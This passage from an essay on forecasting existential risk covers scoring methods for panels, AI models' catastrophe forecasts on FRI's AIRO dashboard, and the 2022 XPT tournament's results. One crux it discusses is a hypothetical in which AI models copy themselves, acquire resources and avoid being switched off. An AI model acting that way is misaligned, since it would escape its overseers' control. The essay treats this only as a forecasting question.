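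Organisers should therefore collect each panelist's own probability as well as their prediction of the group's, as titotal proposed for the question on AI progress. The difference would show how far each panelist thinks they are from the consensus. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that even modest gains, limited to planning one to five years ahead, could save a great many lives.

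### Choice matching

Another method, choice matching, pairs a question whose answer can't be checked with one whose answer can. It groups panelists by their answers to the first question, then pays them based on how well they and the others in their group do on the second.

For example, FRI could ask whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%, then ask for the probability of a harm event by 2031. Suppose everyone who answers "above" gives the harm event a 30% chance, and everyone who answers "below" gives it 10%. Each person's result is the mean of their own Brier score and their group's average.

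A panelist who puts the chance of a harm event at 30% expects the "above" group to score 0.21 and the "below" group to score 0.25. Joining the "below" group would make their expected result worse by 0.02. They do best by joining the group that shares their view, even if it is a minority.

This works only if panelists believe the two answers are correlated. The harm event might be a poor choice, because some panelists think early disasters would lead to rules that prevent catastrophe. A panelist with that view could expect a harm event soon and still put the risk of catastrophe very low. They might do better by misreporting their view and joining the "above" group.

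Conformity is a risk here too. If a worried panelist thinks superforecasters are the most accurate on harm events and expects them to answer "below", that panelist has a reason to answer "below" as well.

The evidence for choice matching is thin. In a study that Lehmann reviews, Zawojska and Krawczyk tried it in Warsaw in 2022, asking residents both what they would pay for new solar panels and how much they would donate to tree planting. The method required people to think that the two amounts rise together, but only 54% did, and 25% thought that one falls as the other rises. Participants said they would pay more for the panels under choice matching, but the researchers had no true figure to compare this with. Participants also reported understanding the survey less well.

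Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that it was too early to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are too complicated for participants to understand, so their incentives can't have much effect.

### Forecasts from AI models

On September 11, 2026, FRI launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast many of the same risks. The forecasts update every week, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

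AIRO uses the four models that score highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. FRI publishes each model's forecasts and the median of the four.

| Forecast | LEAP's median expert, May–June 2026 | AIRO, September 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
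| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' forecasts of catastrophe are higher than the experts' mainly because the models give higher probabilities to AI catastrophe. Subtracting the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from that of any catastrophe leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. This is a rough estimate, since the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference, but it suggests that the two groups' forecasts for other dangers are similar.

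The models' forecasts also differed from one another. Opus 5 forecast a 1.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which is below the median expert's forecast, and GPT-6 Astra forecast a 7.5% chance.

It isn't clear whose forecasts to trust more. AI models have caught up with superforecasters on FRI's main test, but that test consists mostly of short-range questions. Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 article, FRI tested models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. He also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

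The models' forecasts aren't independent of the panel's either. Their training text includes many people's estimates of AI risk, and models that search the web can find LEAP's results. If the AIRO and LEAP forecasts move closer together, that may be only because the models had access to the panel's answers.

Using only four models is reasonable. Wilson found that a team of the ten best AI systems nearly tied with professional forecasters in summer 2026, while a team of all 274 systems lost by 12 points per question. But trends are hard to interpret when the models in such a small group change. If a new model with the same forecast as GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, AIRO's forecast for 2050 would rise from 6% to about 7%, even though no model's forecast had changed. FRI could avoid this by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks and reporting changes only for models present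 throughout, as it did for people in Waves 1 and 8.

AIRO's main advantage is that models don't get tired, so FRI can ask them about many dates, causes and levels of severity, and see how the answers depend on one another. For example, it asked each model to forecast the top score on Epoch AI's index in March 2027, and then to assume the score would be at the 75th percentile of its forecast. Under that assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

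FRI could also use the models to study the problems with tiny probabilities. It could ask for the same risk as a percentage and as odds, or with and without a list of earlier estimates, and repeat each version hundreds of times. Unlike people, the models can answer each time without remembering their earlier answers. Large differences between the versions would show that the forecasts depended partly on the wording.

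Repeating the question cannot show whether 6% is right for 2050. But AIRO also includes smaller events, such as cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and harm from misaligned AI, at several levels of severity. FRI can score short-range forecasts of the less severe events, and compare the models with LEAP's members where both have answered the same question.

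## Whether good scores should change whose catastrophe estimates we trust

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in time to use the score, but organisers can score the person who made it on other questions. Murphy and colleagues suggest that policymakers could find out who forecasts most accurately over the next few years, then rely more on those people about later decades. That reasoning has four steps:

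1. A person or group forecast the early questions better. Their lead must be larger than luck would produce, on questions whose answers have different causes.
2. Their skill lasts. The same people must do well again in a later period, whether AI progress speeds up or slows down.
3. Their skill carries over to catastrophe. Whatever made the early forecasts good must also help with an event that has never happened and may be decades away.
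4. We should give their estimate more weight. This changes nothing unless they see the risk differently from everyone else.

The superforecasters' record is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts, at least in geopolitics. Most of the evidence on the other steps comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from universities, research labs and think tanks. Matt Clancy describes the procedure in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put the superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later the two types debated each other. Participants typically spent dozens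 of hours on the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that FRI paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, but few people changed their minds. At the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the experts' 12% was almost six times the superforecasters' 2.1%.

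The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed even more about whether AI would cause human extinction. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the experts began at 6% and ended at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from twelvefold to about eightfold. Karger doubts that persuasion explains all of the change, because news about AI safety may also have reassured the experts during those months.

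It is hard to know how well either group represented its profession. Readers commenting on FRI's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Karger also mentioned selection in other directions. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time.

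### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. (Clancy counts 59 questions, probably because he doesn't count each date separately.) FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that luck could easily produce.

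Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. On these questions, combining people's forecasts would have improved accuracy far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

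Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but experts were more accurate on AI and superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the median superforecaster had forecast 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

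FRI compared superforecasters with experts on questions in the experts' own fields, so the people who were too hopeful about hydrogen were probably mostly different people from those who forecast AI benchmarks. Their mistakes are therefore weak evidence about whether AI specialists understand AI or just expect fast progress in everything and happened to be right about AI.

### How far the AI results should move a reader

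Suppose one of the two groups understands AI progress better, and a reader doesn't know which. Each result should change the reader's odds according to the probabilities the groups had given it:

new odds = old odds × (experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' probability)

FRI published these probabilities for the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

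| Benchmark | Experts' probability of the actual result | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

If the three results were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios and get odds of 17 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all three tests measure language models, and one unexpectedly strong generation of models could have raised every score. If the results amount to a single surprise, the reader should instead use the typical ratio, which is about 2.6 to 1 (the geometric mean).

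The true odds are probably somewhere in between. If the results have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated questions treats the three benchmarks as about 1.9 independent ones, and the odds are roughly 6 to 1.

AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Including this result raises the product of the ratios to 65, but the geometric mean only to 2.8.

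The next table shows the estimate a reader would reach by applying these odds directly to the two groups' estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100, 12% and 2.1%. The reader's estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how much the reader trusts each group.

| How the reader treats the scores | Odds favouring experts | Estimate if they began by trusting both equally | Estimate if they began with 10% trust in experts |
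|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 38 questions, on which the groups tied | 1 to 1 | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Treats the three benchmarks as one surprise | 2.6 to 1 | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| Treats them as independent | 17 to 1 | 11.5% | 8.6% |

Someone who began by trusting both groups equally can't change their estimate much, because a plain average already depends mostly on the larger number. Someone who strongly preferred the superforecasters could almost triple theirs.

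Karger told Rodriguez in 2024, before FRI had scored the questions, that experts might do better on AI because it was moving quickly. That makes picking out the AI questions after seeing the results less suspicious than it would normally be. He did have some early hints, since he already expected both groups' forecasts of spending on the largest AI training run, $65 million from experts and $35 million from superforecasters, to be too low.

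Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from a contest run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. This is some evidence that the specialists' advantage is real, although both contests used the MATH benchmark, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

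For a question about AI, the middle row of the table is the most defensible because it uses the relevant questions without counting one surprise three times. But using it means assuming that someone who forecasts benchmarks well will forecast catastrophe equally well, which nobody has shown.

### What a correlation near zero can rule out

FRI also looked for a link between individual accuracy and beliefs about risk. It divided participants into four equal groups, from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' median estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

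With 169 people, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction. FRI can therefore rule out a strong link between scores and risk estimates, but not a modest one. Luck in the scores also hides part of any link with underlying skill:

correlation with skill = correlation with scores ÷ √(reliability of the scores)

If the reliability is 0.46, a correlation of 0.15 with the scores corresponds to about 0.22 with skill.

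A correlation of that size could still matter. Suppose one standard deviation in risk estimates is a factor of ten. With a correlation of 0.22, the most skilled quarter of participants would typically give estimates about 3.6 times as high as the least skilled quarter, or lower by the same factor if the correlation is negative. A government might well want to know about a difference that large, but the XPT was too small to detect it reliably.

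A correlation of zero also doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. In this invented example, the true risk is 3%:

| Scores on early questions | Four people's estimates of the risk | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2%, 3%, 3%, 4.5% | 3% |
| Poor | 0.3%, 1%, 9%, 30% | 3% |

The people with good scores are much closer to the truth, so their skill has carried over. But their estimates are no higher or lower than the others' on average, so a correlation between scores and estimates would miss the difference. FRI could look for this pattern by comparing how widely the estimates vary within each accuracy group. Close agreement among the best forecasters would be a modest reason to trust them, unless they agreed only because they had read the same sources.

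The participants with the best scores had no distinctive view of the risk for a policymaker to adopt, so for now the XPT does not show that good forecasters think it is low or high.

### Separating the speed of AI from its danger

Early scores can affect a catastrophe estimate in a more limited way, through the expected speed of AI progress. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Leaving out moderate progress for simplicity, the overall risk is:

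risk = chance of slow progress × 2% + chance of rapid progress × 10%

A reader who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a 4% chance of catastrophe. Suppose strong benchmark results, and the track records of the people who predicted them, persuade the reader to raise the chance of rapid progress to 75%. The estimate then doubles to 8%, though the reader hasn't decided that anyone is a better judge of catastrophe.

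This approach has a limit. Even complete certainty about speed leaves the answer at 2% or 10%, and no benchmark score tests either of those numbers. Two invented panelists, Jonas and Karin, show how much remains open:

| Panelist | Risk if progress is slow | Risk if progress is rapid | Overall, with a 25% chance of rapid progress | Overall, with a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 2% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
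| Karin | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Jonas and Karin could make identical forecasts about every benchmark, receive identical scores and still differ tenfold about catastrophe.

Real forecasters disagree in much the same way. After the XPT, FRI brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12%. But Karger told Rodriguez that the two groups almost agreed on whether AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the concerned group giving this an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%.

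If an existential catastrophe requires AI that capable, dividing each group's estimate of the risk by its estimate of the chance that such AI is developed gives the risk once such AI exists. That risk is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Almost none of their disagreement is about whether powerful AI will arrive this century.

Some of the disagreement does concern timing. When FRI asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics seem to expect danger to come much later, perhaps long after powerful AI appears. Questions about how soon new abilities lead to serious harm might therefore separate the two groups better than questions about the abilities themselves.

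### Reasons to use the scores

People who need a risk estimate already trust some forecasters more than others, often because of their jobs or reputations. Scores would at least be evidence of how well they forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They consider the results a key input in deciding how much weight to give each group's longer-range forecasts.

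Some forecasting habits should also help with almost any question, even one about 2100. These include checking how often similar events have happened, looking for missing evidence and avoiding false certainty.

Organisers could use scores as a minimum standard, leaving out people with very poor records and combining everyone else's estimates. This keeps the benefit of averaging and requires much less evidence than identifying the best forecaster. Scores in the XPT couldn't separate experts from superforecasters, but they easily separated both groups from the public sample.

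The Forecasting Research Institute already makes a similar inference when it argues that AI models' catastrophe forecasts could be an important input because the best models are approaching superforecasters' accuracy. Doubts about whether human forecasting skill carries over to catastrophes apply to the models too.

### Why early skill may not carry over

Karger himself told Rodriguez that it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to reveal who was right about AI's long-run effects. A benchmark question covers one narrow measure of progress, but the risk by 2100 also depends on how businesses use AI, how governments respond and whether safety measures work. He noted that economists still disagree about why some countries grew faster than others, even though they have the data.

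Someone could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about how fast the world economy will grow, which is one of these intermediate steps. XPT participants disagreed strongly about it. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

#### Looking for early questions that matter more

Organisers could choose early questions that bear more directly on catastrophe, which FRI calls cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and to say how much each possible answer would change their estimate of the risk. Karger reported that the best crux was expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25 points.

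A small expected change can hide a large possible one, though. One crux was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance by 2030. They said that if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. For those figures to be consistent, their estimate should fall to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen:

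0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × 0.09%)

The sceptics expected to learn little because they thought the event was very unlikely. If it happens, they should become ten times as worried, and their 1% forecast will get a very poor score. This kind of question is worth asking a panel even if most members expect the answer to change nothing.

#### Too little disagreement to score

Scores can't distinguish between forecasters who give the same answers. Karger found little difference between the median short-run forecasts of the third of XPT participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people with strong concerns about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

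This is compatible with the experts' lead on benchmarks, because worried participants and experts are not the same group, and people with similar median forecasts can disagree about unlikely outcomes. Two people might both expect a score of 50%, while one sees a one-in-five chance of reaching 80% and the other sees a one-in-fourteen chance. Organisers would therefore learn more by asking for the 90th or 95th percentile as well as a central forecast.

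Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest another reason for the pattern. Participants may have looked mainly for evidence that supported their existing views, especially when no outcome was likely to embarrass them. If so, the same person could take less care with a question about 2100 than with one about next year. A good early score would then measure how well someone forecasts when they expect to face the result. Reciprocal scoring might make long-range forecasts somewhat more careful, but it could also reward conformity.

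#### Small probabilities and general outlook

A person can forecast ordinary events well and still be poor at handling tiny probabilities. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When it showed the same people the probabilities of some known rare events, but no new information about AI, their median fell to one in 30 million.

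In a comment on the announcement, an FRI employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because many experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. FRI had not tested this when Karger gave his interview. He suggested testing people on rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning. Those results would be more relevant to a catastrophe estimate than another benchmark score, although forecasters could look up the probability of death by lightning, unlike that of an AI catastrophe.

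Risk estimates may also reflect a person's general outlook. XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics too. Karger thinks this may come from different beliefs about how fragile the world is. A benchmark can't show who is right about that. Questions about smaller crises might help, but only if the groups disagree about them. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so we will learn little from the outcome about which group to trust.

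#### Which accurate people to choose

The answer may also depend on how we define a good forecaster. The XPT participants who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. FRI is testing whether this ability is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement, but someone may be good at it just because they hold conventional views.

As evidence in the other direction, a reader of FRI's announcement noted that three forecasters or groups that had done especially well in Alexander's annual contests, including the team Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and that these people may belong to the same community as well as being skilled forecasters. Anyone who chooses the best forecasters after seeing their risk estimates can probably find a group to support either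 side.

Ordinary forecasting skill may help less with AI than it usually does. Alexander calls AI an anomaly for this reason, although some experts don't think there is a problem. If he is right, a superforecaster's record in world politics is a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about AI. But the experts also underestimated progress, so it doesn't follow that we should trust them instead.

Both groups' estimates of catastrophe could be too high, or both too low, and Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between them. He advised decision-makers to try each group's estimate and see whether their decision changes. If it doesn't, they don't need to choose between the groups. According to Rodriguez, Clancy's conclusions about the value of science did depend on which group's estimate was used. In such cases, Karger advised being less confident in the conclusion.

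### How accuracy fades with distance

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years. The XPT's first results extend the record to almost three years. A question about catastrophe by 2100 may take 25 times as long to resolve, and nobody has tested forecasters over such a long period.

The available evidence suggests that forecasts get worse much sooner. LEAP's FrontierMath question is a small example. The median expert's range held for 2025, but AI has already passed the ranges for 2027 and 2030. Because AI progress accelerated, the same people's forecasts on the same question were less accurate for later years.

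Much larger datasets don't yet settle how quickly this happens. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. The questions looked anywhere from hours to years ahead, so the good overall results could come mainly from the shorter ones. None looked several decades ahead.

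We can see why the rate matters with a simple model. Suppose that each time the forecasting distance doubles, people's skill at the new distance correlates at 0.8 with their skill at the old one. Going from 2.5 years to 80 takes five doublings, so the correlation between skill at those two distances is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. We would then expect someone one standard deviation better than average on the early questions to be only a third of a standard deviation better at 80 years. If the correlation per doubling were 0.5, that advantage would shrink to about 0.03 standard deviations.

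FRI plans to start measuring this with the XPT by comparing participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the people who forecast well over two years also do well over eight, that will be the first direct evidence that this kind of skill extends to longer-range forecasts. The comparison with 2050 would be much more informative, but it will come too late for most decisions about AI.

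### The test planned for 2027 and 2030

Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat the XPT's comparison with LEAP. As questions resolve in 2027 and 2030, they will identify the most accurate people in each group and check whether their long-run forecasts about AI differ from everyone else's. LEAP improves on the XPT in three ways:

- Members must answer all or almost all of the questions. This makes their scores easier to compare than those of people who chose different questions.
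- Each member gives one forecast per question, at about the same time as everyone else. XPT participants could revise their forecasts over several months.
- Members don't work in teams. Their answers depend less on which colleagues they happened to have.

The test can only use LEAP members who answered both the early questions and the one about catastrophe, so it won't include many more people than the XPT did. If about as many experts and superforecasters answered both Waves 1 and 9 as answered both Waves 1 and 8, there will be roughly 264 such members. The margin of error for a correlation near zero would then be about 0.12, compared with 0.15 in the XPT. Most of the improvement will have to come from more reliable scores, which require a varied set of resolved questions.

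Comparing experts with superforecasters may also become less useful. The Forecasting Research Institute found in Wave 8 that the two groups now hold similar views about the pace of AI. If they give the same forecasts, they will get the same scores. But their 2025 answers differed more, and individuals still differ widely.

A positive result could easily mislead. Suppose half the panel gives rapid progress a 75% chance and the other half gives it 25%, and everyone accepts that the risk is 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. The first half will put the overall risk at 8% and the second half at 4%. If AI advances quickly, the first half will score better on the early questions, and FRI would find that the more accurate forecasters see twice as much risk, even though everyone agrees about how dangerous AI is at any given speed. If AI advances slowly, FRI would find the reverse.

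The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can avoid this mistake by comparing accurate and inaccurate members' Wave 9 answers for the same scenario. If accurate members still give much higher or lower estimates, the two groups disagree about more than how fast AI will progress. FRI should use these 2026 answers even if it asks again later, because members who learn what the best forecasters think may copy their answers.

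The two dates also allow a check on whether skill lasts. If it does, members who do well on questions that resolve by the end of 2027 should also do well on different questions in 2030. FRI will show members how they performed and test whether this feedback improves their later forecasts. That could help the panel, but it complicates the comparison, because members with poor early scores may catch up.

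More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome.
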